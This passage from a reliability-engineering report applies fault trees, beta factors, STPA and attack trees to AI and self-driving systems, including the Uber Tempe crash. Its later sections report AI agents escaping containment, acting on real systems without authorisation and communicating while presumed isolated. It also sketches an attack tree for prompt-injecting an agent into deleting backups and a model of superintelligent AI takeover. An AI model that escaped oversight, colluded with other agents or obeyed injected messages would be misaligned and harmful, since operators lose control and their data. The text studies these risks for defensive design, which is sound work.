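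Three models read the same saved pages for nine substances, ten times each. Three of the 270 calls failed because of server errors, leaving 267 valid runs. A voter then kept every hazard statement that at least two models had reported. Two substances had one hazard statement and seven had more. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that 80% of future requests would be for substances with more than one hazard statement.

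| System | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.0005 to 0.0361 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 0.0822 to 0.1263 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 0.3390 to 0.3769 |
| Majority vote, predicted | | | 0.0357 to 0.0620 |
| Majority vote, measured | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 0.0120 to 0.0499 |

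The predicted interval comes from the three models' failure counts and assumes that the models fail independently, any two failures defeat the vote, and the voter itself fails one time in a thousand. By this estimate, the vote is much safer than Gemini or Qwen but probably no safer than GPT-5-mini alone, because the two weaker models can outvote it. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes on the pages with several statements, but if the other two fail independently, they would outvote it on about 4% of those pages.

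A designer should therefore compare a vote with its best member, as Tunctürk and colleagues recommend, but may not know which model is best before testing. A vote protects a company that would otherwise have picked Qwen, as it might well do to save money or keep its data in-house.

Voting helps less as the voter becomes less reliable. If the voter fails on 5% of requests, the predicted interval for the whole system rises to 0.083–0.108. This overlaps with the interval for Gemini, the middle model, so voting has lost most of its advantage over using Gemini alone. If the voter fails on 10% of requests, the system is worse than Gemini.

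Changing the beta factor has much less effect. Raising it from 0 to 1 moves the upper end of the interval from 0.062 to 0.072 and barely changes the lower end. The effect is small because Tunctürk and colleagues apply the beta factor to the strongest model's failures, which are so rare that even sharing all of them adds little. The greater danger is that Gemini and Qwen fail on the same pages. If Qwen failed on every page where Gemini failed, the two would outvote GPT-5-mini on about 10% of the pages with several statements, or 8% of all requests. No beta factor in this model represents that case, so an analyst would have to add it as a separate basic event.

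In the experiment, Gemini and Qwen never failed in the same round, although about three such rounds would be expected if their failures were independent. This is very weak evidence about whether the models' failures are related, because all of Gemini's failures came from one of the seven substances and all of Qwen's came from three others. If one failing substance for Gemini and three for Qwen were chosen at random, the probability of no overlap would be 4/7.

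The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures. It failed once, on acetone, after a server error had removed Gemini's answer. The system was designed to then require the two remaining models to agree, so when Qwen left out one statement, the voter dropped that statement. The calculation does not include this fallback, so it does not cover the only failure of the vote that occurred.

The intervals are also narrower than the evidence justifies. They show how the estimate depends on the statistical method's starting assumptions, but leave out the uncertainty from having few tests. The method treats the 267 runs as independent, although reading the acetone page ten times provides little evidence about other substances. Tunctürk and colleagues put the effective sample size between 9 and 267. If GPT-5-mini's 90 correct runs amount to only nine independent trials, its failure probability could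 be as high as 28% at 95% confidence. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the interval for GPT-5-mini widened to between 0.004 and 0.335, and the predicted interval for the vote to between 0.048 and 0.407. They conclude that the sample is too small to tell whether the vote or the best model is more reliable.

The nine substances were a convenience sample, and the models may have learned the classifications in training instead of reading them from the page. The experiment is therefore more useful for its method than for its numbers, which do not provide a beta factor that an analyst could use elsewhere.

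### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

An analyst without a beta factor can still calculate a worst case. Two basic events cannot occur together more often than the rarer one occurs, however dependent they are, so the output of an AND gate is at most as probable as its least probable input. The probability of an OR gate's output is at most the sum of its inputs' probabilities.

For the braking example, this worst case is too pessimistic to be useful. If the camera model misses 1% of pedestrians and the radar misses 2%, both miss at most 1%. This bound is the same as the camera's own miss rate, so it includes no benefit from adding the radar. The driver also fails to brake in 1% of encounters, and in the worst case these are the same encounters in which both detectors miss. For the car with both a radar and a second brake circuit, the bound is 101 accidents in 10,000 encounters,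 the same as for a car with no automatic braking. This is more than 400 times the 22.7 per million calculated with beta factors of 0.1.

Bhardwaj and colleagues describe the same problem for a chain of agents that must all succeed. If there are m agents with success probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the chain succeeds with a probability of at least

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)

or zero if this is negative. Four agents that each succeed on 75% of tasks have a guaranteed success rate of zero, because each could fail on a different quarter of the tasks. In general, the guarantee is zero whenever the average success rate is 1 − 1/m or less. For ten agents, that means 90%.

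The bound becomes more informative if the analyst has measured how often some of the agents succeed together. Bhardwaj and colleagues compute the worst pattern of dependence that fits these measurements, allowing for sampling error. They tested this method on four copies of one model, which all succeeded together on 53% of 717 tasks. Using the success rates of single agents and pairs, the method guaranteed a joint success rate of only 25%. Adding the rates for groups of three raised this to 41%. Simply counting the tasks on which all four succeeded would have guaranteed about 50%, so the method is most useful when nobody has run the whole system together.

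A standard statistical model of dependence, fitted to data on pairs of components, can misestimate how often three components succeed together. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example with three components that each succeed 60% of the time, and any two of which succeed together 46.5% of the time. The standard model gives a probability of 39.2% that all three succeed, but another pattern of dependence fits the same single-component and pair data exactly and gives only 33.0%. When the researchers simulated this second pattern, the standard model's lower limit on the probability, meant to hold 95% of the time, held in 36% of trials with 250 observations and in only 1% with 2,000, because the additional data narrowed the model's uncertainty around the wrong value.

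The beta factor is also a dependence model, so an analyst who estimates it from pairs of detectors and then applies it to three could overestimate or underestimate how often all three fail together.

### The case for testing sensors separately

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, proposed a way to avoid the impossible amount of testing needed to demonstrate very low accident rates. If a manufacturer can show that different sensors fail almost independently, it can test each one separately and multiply their failure probabilities. The paper's target was at most one safety-critical sensing mistake in a billion hours, the same as the target for an airliner's worst failures.

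Instead, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would build three sensing systems on different technologies and let the car follow the majority. They don't require complete independence. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that two of the systems make a mistake, it is enough that

P(both make the mistake) ≤ c × p₁ × p₂

for some constant c. If each system misses a danger with a probability of at most p, the majority misses it with a probability of at most 3cp², because there are three pairs. The same holds for false alarms, so the probability of either mistake is at most 6cp². With c equal to 1 and p equal to one in 100,000, this gives 0.6 in a billion. Each system then needs around 100,000 test examples instead of a billion.

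The argument depends on c being small, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues support by describing how the sensors work. Bad weather affects a camera but not a radar, while metal objects can cause errors in a radar but rarely in a camera. Fog and heavy rain affect both cameras and lidars, but the researchers expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report some that do not exist. They consider approximate independence likely because misses and false alarms are separate mistakes in their analysis, but they offer no measurements to confirm it.

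The argument fails even with a modest beta factor. Suppose each system makes a mistake once in 100,000 hours, and 10% of these mistakes have a cause shared with the other system. The two then fail together once in a million hours, which is a thousand times the target for the whole car. In the formula, c would be 10,000. If the maker improved the systems without removing the shared causes, c would grow, because the product p₁ × p₂ falls faster than the probability of a shared failure.

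Butler and Finelli's objection about separately written programs also applies to testing whether c is small. To meet the target, each pair of systems may make the same mistake at most about once in six billion hours. Showing this would take about 18 billion hours of testing without a joint mistake, six times as long as testing the whole car directly. Separate tests showing that each system is good cannot show that the systems fail independently.

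*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, a 2020 variant, criticises the usual practice of combining camera, radar and lidar data into a single picture of the road. It proposes two channels, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar, each able to drive the car alone. This removes the fusion software as a shared cause of failure, but both channels are still exposed to the same weather and pedestrians.

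Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) examined separate testing experimentally in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. They first estimated that showing directly that a self-driving car is safer than a human driver would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's annual economic output at the time. In their most favourable case, splitting the task between two independent subsystems would reduce the amount of data needed by a factor of about 29,000.

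They then trained neural networks to recognise handwritten characters and small photographs, varying how much the networks had in common. Even networks with separate training data, different architectures and different starting values had errors with a correlation of about 0.60. If errors are rare and two networks make them equally often, the second is also wrong on about 60% of the images that the first gets wrong, which corresponds to a beta factor of 0.6. Some of the overlap may come from images too ambiguous for any network to classify reliably, such as a letter O that looks like a zero.

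Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train the networks to make different errors. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, as a simple stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not nearly enough to allow the saving in test data that independence would. These were small academic datasets, and views of one digit from several sides have more in common than a photograph and a radar echo, so the result doesn't show how much a real radar would help.

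*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a more recent work on real sensors, explains where the independence assumption is likely to fail. It considers the assumption reasonable for isolated environmental conditions, as when sunlight blinds the camera but the radar keeps measuring distances. The assumption is less plausible for software faults that freeze or delay the data before the car combines them. Calibration errors, which shift the sensors' positions relative to one another, are also a problem, because each sensor can appear to work normally while the combined data are wrong. The paper discusses kinds of fault but gives no rate for any of them.

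*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundant sensors by the failure conditions they cover, not by their number. Two sensors often provide different information. A radar, for example, may detect an object ahead but be unable to tell a pedestrian from a signpost. If the car needs that distinction before it brakes, the radar is not a full backup for the camera model, so an AND gate over the two would be wrong.

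### What value an analyst can defend

Until better data exist, an analyst could start from the following values for two parts that do the same job on the same input.

| Pair | Values from the experiments | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one language model | 0.9 to 0.98 | 1 |
| Two different language models | 0.75 to 0.96 | 0.9 |
| Two separately trained image networks | About 0.6 | 0.6 |
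| Camera model and radar or lidar | No comparable count | Try 0.1 and 0.6 |

Using a value of 1 for two copies gives the second copy no credit, which is simpler than debating whether the true value is a few percent lower. This value does not apply to crashes or intermittent errors, because a second copy can still help with those.

The range for two different language models comes from one preprint, which tested fairly small models that failed on more than a third of the tasks. More capable models may share a larger or smaller fraction of their failures. Using a value of 0.3 or 0.1 would require measurements on the specific pair, and it is not enough that the models come from different companies. The value for image networks comes from toy datasets, so it is also only a cautious starting point.

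For the camera and radar, it is best to test whether the decision depends on the beta factor. The original car has 201 accidents per million encounters. With both backups, it has 22.7 if the detectors' beta factor is 0.1, about 72 if it is 0.6, and 111 if it is 1. The second brake circuit is worth having in every case, because its own beta factor has not changed. The radar reduces accidents from 111 to 23 if the detectors' beta factor is 0.1, but only to 72 if it is 0.6, so a maker choosing between a radar and better pedestrian detection at night needs to know which value is closer to the truth.

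Testers can measure how often a camera model and a radar miss the same pedestrian without measuring the beta factor of every possible cause. They run both detectors on 10,000 representative encounters and count how many of the camera's misses the radar also missed. If the camera misses about 100 of the 10,000 pedestrians and the radar misses 20 of those 100, the probability that both miss the same pedestrian is 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002. The analyst can enter this in the fault tree as a single basic event. With only 100 camera misses, the true value of the radar's 20% miss rate could lie anywhere between 13% and 29%, but even the upper end is far better supported than a figure borrowed from another pair of detectors.

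## Failures that AND and OR gates describe badly

Some accidents do not fit the AND and OR gates of a fault tree, even if better measurements correct its probabilities. Two failures may cause a disaster only if they happen in a particular order. An accident can also happen when every part works as designed. Unlike a worn valve, an attacker or an AI agent trying to finish a task may search for a way around the safeguards.

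### Failures in the wrong order

Suppose a car has a main camera, a backup camera and a switch that activates the backup when the main camera fails. If the switch fails before the main camera does, the car loses its camera view. If the main camera fails first, the switch has already activated the backup, so its later failure does no harm. An ordinary AND gate over "the switch fails" and "the main camera fails" counts both cases as a loss of camera view. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe dynamic fault trees, which add gates for such cases.

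The output of a priority-AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur in order from left to right. Here the analyst would draw the switch on the left and the main camera on the right. Basgöze and colleagues note that if no one repairs anything, the gate's output can never occur after a failure out of order.

A spare gate represents a part with one or more spares. When the part fails, the first spare takes over, then the next, and the gate's output event occurs when none is left. Two spare gates can share a spare, but only one of them can use it. A spare's failure rate while idle is its normal rate multiplied by a dormancy factor between 0 and 1, which is low for a spare tyre in the boot, for example.

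A functional-dependency gate models a trigger event that makes several parts fail, such as a dead power supply that stops both cameras. If nothing is repaired, the analyst can get the same result by putting the trigger under an OR gate with each part, as for any other shared cause. If repairs are possible, the OR gate is right only when fixing the trigger also restores the parts. It would be wrong for a power surge that destroys both cameras, because replacing the power supply does not repair them.

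How much the order matters depends on the numbers. Let the switch fail at a constant rate λ₁ and the main camera at a constant rate λ₂. If the camera dies at time u, the switch must have broken before u, so the probability of this accident within a time t is

∫₀ᵗ λ₂e^(−λ₂u) × (1 − e^(−λ₁u)) du ≈ λ₁λ₂t²/2

The approximation holds for rare failures and is half the figure an ordinary AND gate gives. If three rare failures must occur in one particular order, the ordinary gate's figure is six times too high. An ordinary tree therefore overestimates the risk in these cases, which is the safer error, and many analysts could accept the factor of two when only two events are involved.

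An ordinary fault tree is dangerous when one failure makes the next more likely, because it underestimates the chance that both happen. Two cooling pumps that share a load might each have a 1% chance of failing in a year. If they fail independently, both fail in 1 year out of 10,000. But if a pump fails at ten times the rate when it has to carry the whole load, both fail in almost 10 years out of 10,000.

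Analysts usually calculate such cases with a Markov model, which lists the system's possible states and the rate at which it moves from one to another. The two pumps need three states: both running, one running and none running. A computer then works out how likely each state is at any time. If order matters, the states must also record the order in which parts failed, and their number grows very quickly. Ruijters and Stoelinga convert a tree with three basic events into a model with 16 states. With ten basic events, there are 1,024 combinations of failed parts but 9,864,101 possible failure sequences. Programs reduce the number of states by merging them. In the 16-state example, the accident requires the second part to fail before the third, so if the third fails before the second, the program can treat everything that follows as a single safe state.

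Basgöze and colleagues reduce the work further by using Markov models only for the branches that contain dynamic gates. Their program finds these branches, calculates the failure probability of each, and replaces each with a single basic event. It then solves the rest of the tree with a binary decision diagram. On a set of 124 dynamic trees, this was much faster than using one Markov model for each whole tree. The method requires that a branch share no events with the rest of the tree. It helps most when the dynamic gates are near the bottom, and it can't separate anything when a priority-AND gate is at the very top.

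Dynamic gates also need data on how often components fail over time. Basgöze and colleagues assume constant failure rates, which is reasonable for a switch. But when a camera model misses a pedestrian, the relevant figure is the probability of failure per encounter, and the miss ends a second later. Dynamic gates are therefore useful for the hardware around a learned component, such as dead sensors and changeover switches, but seldom for the component's wrong outputs.

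A priority-AND gate also does not record how much time passes between two failures. Bozzano (2017), in *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems*, describes the timed failure propagation graph, a diagram that does. Each link has a shortest and a longest delay, and a list of the operating modes in which the failure can spread along it. Engineers can use the graph to check whether an alarm will come early enough for anyone to act on it.

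### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 and helped run the experiment with 27 programs, has a more basic objection to fault trees. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she argues that they and similar tools, most of them 50 to 70 years old, rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. These tools are good for finding parts that fail, but Thomas, in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, says they do not identify flawed requirements, software errors and harmful interactions between parts. Thomas calls accidents caused by such interactions component interaction accidents and considers them increasingly common.

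*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes a maintenance assistant, built on a language model, that retrieves a superseded procedure and presents it as current. A technician follows it and does the wrong thing. Yet the search found a document that matched the question, the model summarised it correctly, and the technician did as instructed. Perhaps nobody had required the search to check for a newer version.

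Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. In her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst starts from the system's controllers, which may be computers, people or organisations, and examines how their commands could lead to harm. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) divides the method into four steps. The analyst defines the losses and hazards to prevent, diagrams who controls what and what feedback each controller receives, identifies the unsafe control actions, and works out the scenarios that could lead to them.

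An unsafe control action is a command that, in certain circumstances, causes a hazard either when it is given or when it is not. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* distinguishes four types and illustrates them with a chemical reactor in which a computer controls a catalyst valve and a cooling-water valve. The hazard is that catalyst is in the reactor while no water flows through the condenser.

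| Type | Example for the cooling water |
|---|---|
| Missing command | The computer does not open the water valve although the catalyst valve is open |
| Command that causes the hazard | It closes the water valve while the catalyst valve is open |
| Wrong time or order | It opens the water valve too long after the catalyst valve |
| Wrong duration | It stops before the water valve is fully open |

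Any of these can happen when both valves work and the computer follows its program exactly. The description always includes the circumstances. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023) gives the example of a computer that shifts a vehicle into park while it is moving. The same command is harmless when the vehicle is standing still, so the computer would pass a test of whether it can send the command.

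Fault tree practitioners have a good reply to part of this criticism, because both handbooks already cover more than broken parts. An analyst can add "the catalyst valve opens before the water flows" to a tree as a command fault, like the drawbridge that lifts at the wrong moment. STPA also does not produce probabilities, so a car maker cannot use it to work out whether a radar or a second brake circuit would prevent more accidents.

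The reply does less to explain how the analyst would think of such an event. An analyst who asks how a valve could fail will think of rust and loose wires. Commands given in the wrong order are more likely to come to mind when the analyst goes through every command and asks when it would be dangerous, as STPA requires. STPA is therefore most useful before the tree is built, as a source of events to put in it.

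The evidence that STPA finds more scenarios than older methods is not as independent as it should be. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) states that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods had found and many more, often involving software or no failure at all. Kim cites a trial by the Japanese space agency on an unmanned spacecraft with the same outcome. But Leveson and Thomas are judging their own method, and a longer list is not necessarily better. Its length depends on how much time the analysts had and how finely they divided the scenarios. The handbook also says that STPA ensures all potential causes are included, but no method can ensure this because the analyst still has to think of the circumstances. In slides from 2025, Thomas proposes a more formal procedure for the last step of STPA, partly because new practitioners can get stuck there and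 analysts need a way to find gaps.

### The Tempe crash as a fault tree

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was in control, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds in detail. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car.

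The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. Over the next four seconds, the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. At each change, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

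The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then held back the brakes for one second without warning the operator. Uber had added this delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. By the end of it a collision was unavoidable, and the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the severity of a crash, so the system sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had looked up about a second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, and the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

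The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and emergency braking, both of which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands.

```
Car does not avoid a pedestrian crossing its path        [AND]
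|
|-- Uber's system does not brake hard enough in time     [AND]
|     |-- M  it keeps changing its classification of her
|     |-- H  it discards her earlier positions each time    (by design)
|     |-- L  it delays and limits emergency braking         (by design)
|
|-- O  the operator does not react in time
|
|-- V  Volvo's emergency braking does not act               (switched off)
```

The tree has a single minimal cut set, {M, H, L, O, V}. H, L and V had a probability of one on every trip, because Uber had decided that the system should work this way, so the accident needed only M and O. People crossing between crosswalks are common. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to watch for such people. An engineer who saw five events under AND gates might think the car was better protected than it was.

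L covers two design choices, the one-second delay and the limits on braking, and the delay mattered less than it may seem. When the software recognised the danger, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at almost 70 km/h. By the NTSB's figures, braking immediately but within Uber's limits on force and how quickly it could build up would still have left an impact speed of a little over 50 km/h. Braking as hard as the tyres allowed would have stopped the car in about 21 metres. Brakes need a moment to take hold, so the car might still have hit her, but slowly.

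Volvo simulated the crash with its own system switched on, varying the woman's walking speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. An analyst should not enter 3/20 as the probability of V, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and Volvo chose the variations to resemble this one crash. Still, the result shows that the disabled system could have greatly changed the outcome. Uber later removed both obstacles to using it by moving its own radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system's braking commands would take priority. It resumed testing with the Volvo system active nine months after the crash.

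Once M had occurred, the operator was the only safeguard left, and Uber had reason to know that this safeguard was weak. The operator spent 34% of her driving time on that trip looking down towards her phone. This suggests that O was nearer to the 0.3 assumed earlier for an inattentive driver than to 0.01, although the 34% is not itself the value of O, since a short glance may do no harm. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and even so it had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

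About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator took over logging events on a tablet and had to look away from the road to do it. With two people, the tree would have had another AND gate under O, although both could have become inattentive for the same reasons.

The NTSB gives the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Its contributing factors include Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, both of which it traces to an inadequate safety culture. They also include the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. "Inadequate safety culture" would be a poor basic event, because nobody could say on which trips it occurs or how it leads to an accident by itself. Its effects appear in the tree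 as the three events with a probability of one and the high value of O, but the tree omits the connection between them. Uber delayed the braking, accepted the loss of Volvo's system and removed the second operator, and each of these decisions relied on the same person paying attention.

STPA can represent such decisions because its control diagram can include the company. Uber's managers controlled the operators through rules but seldom used the feedback from the cameras. The diagram would show that gap as readily as a missing sensor. At the level of the car, one unsafe control action is switching off Volvo's braking while Uber's own system cannot brake as hard. Another is commanding braking too late to avoid hitting a person who is already crossing.

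These things are easy to find in a crash that the NTSB has already explained. A fault tree drawn in 2017 with a 0.01 probability of operator failure could have made the tests look acceptable. An STPA done then might have raised doubts about the delay in braking, but it could not have shown whether the delay prevented more harm from false alarms than it caused. Answering that question requires probabilities and a second tree for unnecessary braking. Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h.

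Uber's engineers could have included H, L and V in an ordinary fault tree, as long as they modelled the car as it actually drove rather than as Volvo had built it. Deciding how managers should supervise operators, or who may switch off a safeguard, requires a method that covers the organisation.

### Safeguards against an opponent

A fixed probability suits a relay's failures, which do not depend on the system's defenses against them, but it does not suit attacks, because attackers choose how to attack based on the defenses. If a company locks the front door, burglars try the windows, so the probability of a break-in through a window depends on the lock on the door.

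Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities also understates the risk from an attacker who can retry. Suppose two barriers each let through one attempt in a hundred, independently. An AND gate gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 that a single attempt passes both, but someone who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the attacker can also see which attempts passed the first barrier and repeat a successful one, passing the first barrier takes 100 attempts on average and passing the second takes another 100, so the second barrier only doubles the expected number of attempts. Designers can make this harder by limiting the number of attempts and by not revealing which barrier stopped an attempt.

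An AI agent can do the same without any wish to cause harm. If it lacks permission to change a file with one tool, it may try another to complete its task. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites cyber evaluations, run with the usual safeguards reduced or switched off, in which agents got past their containment or affected real systems. It describes failures at four levels: the agent found a way out, did not stop at the intended boundary, acted on real systems without authorisation, and did so in a poorly supervised test environment. An analyst who treated these as four independent events and multiplied their probabilities would get far too low a figure, because one search for a solution can lead the agent through the first three, and supervision was weak throughout. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents presumed to be isolated from one another had communicated,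 so the assumption of independence failed there too.

Security engineers adapt fault trees into attack trees, which Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999. The attacker's goal replaces the top event, and the attacker's steps replace the basic events. An OR gate gives the attacker a choice of routes, while an AND gate requires the attacker to complete every step. Each step can have a value in money or time instead of a probability. The value of an AND gate is the sum of its steps' values, and the value of an OR gate is the lowest among its routes.

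```
Get the company's backup deleted                    [OR]    3 hours
|
|-- Log in as an administrator                      [AND]  24 hours
|     |-- steal the password                               20 hours
|     |-- get past the second login check                   4 hours
|
|-- Make the company's AI agent delete it           [AND]   3 hours
      |-- put a message where the agent will read it        1 hour
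      |-- word it so that the agent obeys                   2 hours
```

Suppose the company trains the agent to resist such messages, so that a successful wording now takes 40 hours to find. That route then takes 41 hours, but the time needed for the whole attack rises only to 24 hours, because the attacker will steal the password instead. Training the agent further would not lengthen the attack until the login is harder to break. In a fault tree for random failures, by contrast, improving either branch of an OR gate always lowers the total probability of failure.

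Minimal cut sets and path sets remain useful. Each minimal cut set is now a complete attack, and the company can stop every attack in the tree by making all the steps in any one minimal path set impossible. In this example, removing the agent's permission to delete backups closes one route completely, however clever the message. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends this kind of restriction. Its advice is to describe an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but to give the agent no more authority than an untrusted account and to enforce the limits with checks that the agent cannot waive.

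An attack tree contains only the routes that its authors have thought of, and its estimates of attacker effort can suddenly become too high. Once somebody publishes a message that works, others can find the wording in minutes. Hours of work are also a poor measure of difficulty when the attacker is an AI agent, because it can run many copies of itself at once. To find new routes, a company has to let skilled people or other agents attack the system, and repeat this after every important change, since attackers respond to a new defence by trying other routes.

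The results of such tests do not belong in a fault tree as ordinary failure probabilities. If testers make 10,000 attempts and all fail, the rule of three would put the chance of success below 3 in 10,000 per attempt. But the rule assumes that the tested attempts are a random sample of future ones, and future attackers will choose theirs with knowledge the testers lacked. It is more accurate to report how many attempts the testers made, how much time and access they had, and which safeguards were active. An analyst who still needs a number for the tree can assume that an attack takes place, try several values for its chance of success, and check whether the accident remains acceptably rare even when that chance is one.

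## Fault trees for catastrophic risk from advanced AI

Analysts have also used fault trees for disasters that have never happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites the 1975 Reactor Safety Study as an example of how this can work. That study calculated the risk of a reactor catastrophe from smaller events that engineers could observe. But nobody has observed most of the smaller events that would lead to a catastrophe caused by a future AI.

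### A tree for superintelligent AI

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for an AI that becomes much more intelligent than people in every respect. The process starts with a seed AI, which can improve its own software or hardware. Each version then builds a better one, which Barrett and Baum call takeoff. Eventually an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a large enough lead in technology and other resources to dominate the world.

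```
A superintelligent AI causes a global catastrophe          [AND]
|
|-- An AI gains a decisive strategic advantage             [AND]
|     |-- superintelligence through takeoff is possible
|     |-- people create a seed AI
|     |-- containment fails
|
|-- The AI's actions are unsafe                            [AND]
      |-- human attempts to make its goals safe fail
      |-- the AI does not make its own goals safe
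      |-- nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely
```

All six conditions have to hold, so preventing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. But some may be impossible to prevent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that nobody could deter an AI with such an advantage. If he is right, the last condition has a probability of one, as did the failure of the safeguards that Uber had switched off, and prevention depends on the other five.

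Barrett and Baum define the top event less precisely than the handbooks require. They deliberately leave open what counts as a global catastrophe, except to assume that losing control to an AI is not one in itself. An analyst would have to settle this before giving the top event a probability. The tree also covers only AIs that improve themselves, so it could not be used to calculate the total risk from AI.

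Below the six conditions, an OR gate joins three possibilities for the seed AI: it has a new design, emulates a whole human brain, or is of some other type. Brain emulation has its own AND gate because it requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form and simulating the result. In the branch for unsafe goals, Barrett and Baum consider three ways of trying to make the AI's goals safe: proving mathematically before launch that they will be safe, training the AI during takeoff somewhat as parents train a child, and anything else. Each can fail because nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each of these five failures can happen before or during takeoff, so the branch has 30 basic events.

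Barrett and Baum were not always sure which gate to use. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, including safe goals, goals that stay the same as the AI changes, and openness to correction during takeoff. If any one measure is enough to keep the AI safe, an AND gate joins their failures. If the AI needs all four, an OR gate does. Barrett and Baum mark the gate "AND/OR?" and suggest giving each possibility a probability. If each measure fails independently with a probability of 0.2, the AND gate gives 0.0016 and the OR gate 0.59. If both gates are equally likely to be right, the average is about 0.30, nearly all of it from the OR gate. Finding out which gate is correct would help much more than better estimates for the four measures.

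They describe one gate inconsistently, though they do not mark it as uncertain. They write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail "or" if the containment of the finished superintelligence fails, but then explain that both must fail. An AND gate fits better, because an AI that never takes off does not need containing and a contained one has no decisive advantage. If each safeguard failed independently with a probability of 0.1, the probability that containment fails would be 0.01 with an AND gate and 0.19 with an OR gate.

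Barrett and Baum also added five possible interventions: having boards review risky research, supporting safety research, enhancing human abilities, confining the AI, and using other AIs to keep it in check. Arrows connect each intervention to the events it could make less likely. The model is meant to help people see where the main uncertainties lie, which early developments to watch, and where intervening might help.

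Barrett and Baum's fault tree contains no probabilities. They explain that many of the values are highly uncertain and that estimating them rigorously would take much more research. The probabilities can't be estimated from observed frequencies, because no superintelligence exists. Some of the events could never have a frequency. For example, superintelligence through takeoff is either possible or not, so a probability of 0.5 that it is possible would describe someone's uncertainty.

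The product of six guesses is also very sensitive to small changes in each one. If each condition has a probability of 0.5, given that the ones before it hold, the catastrophe has a probability of 1.6%. If each has a probability of 0.8, the result is 26%. Two people who disagree moderately about each step could therefore disagree by a factor of 17 about the probability of catastrophe.

The words "given that the ones before it hold" matter because the two sides of the tree are not independent. During a fast takeoff, people have no time to contain the AI or train its goals. Barrett and Baum point out that training during takeoff requires a slow takeoff, but fast takeoff appears as an event only in the containment branch. To calculate with the tree, an analyst would have to repeat that event under goal safety, as with the brakes in the car example.

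### Risk assessment for general-purpose AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of harms. Its method is for general-purpose AI, systems that can attempt almost any kind of task. Assessors consider how a system's capabilities, specialist knowledge and access to the outside world could each lead to harm. They also work backwards from possible harms, and the paper suggests using fault trees for this. For example, mass manipulation of the public would require an AI that can model human psychology well, which in turn requires strong reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour.

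Assessors have to consider the harm an AI causes by doing its task well, as well as the harm from its mistakes. An AI that writes excellent malware for a criminal has succeeded at its task, so an analyst who looked only for errors would leave this event out of the fault tree.

Assessors then divide each scenario into steps and estimate them one by one. Wisakanto and colleagues give this simplified example:

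P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse)

The probabilities can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent, because each one is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The estimates can come from tests, monitoring of deployed systems, theory or expert judgement. For instance, if testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, the assessor treats this as partial evidence for one step and considers how closely the test resembled real misuse.

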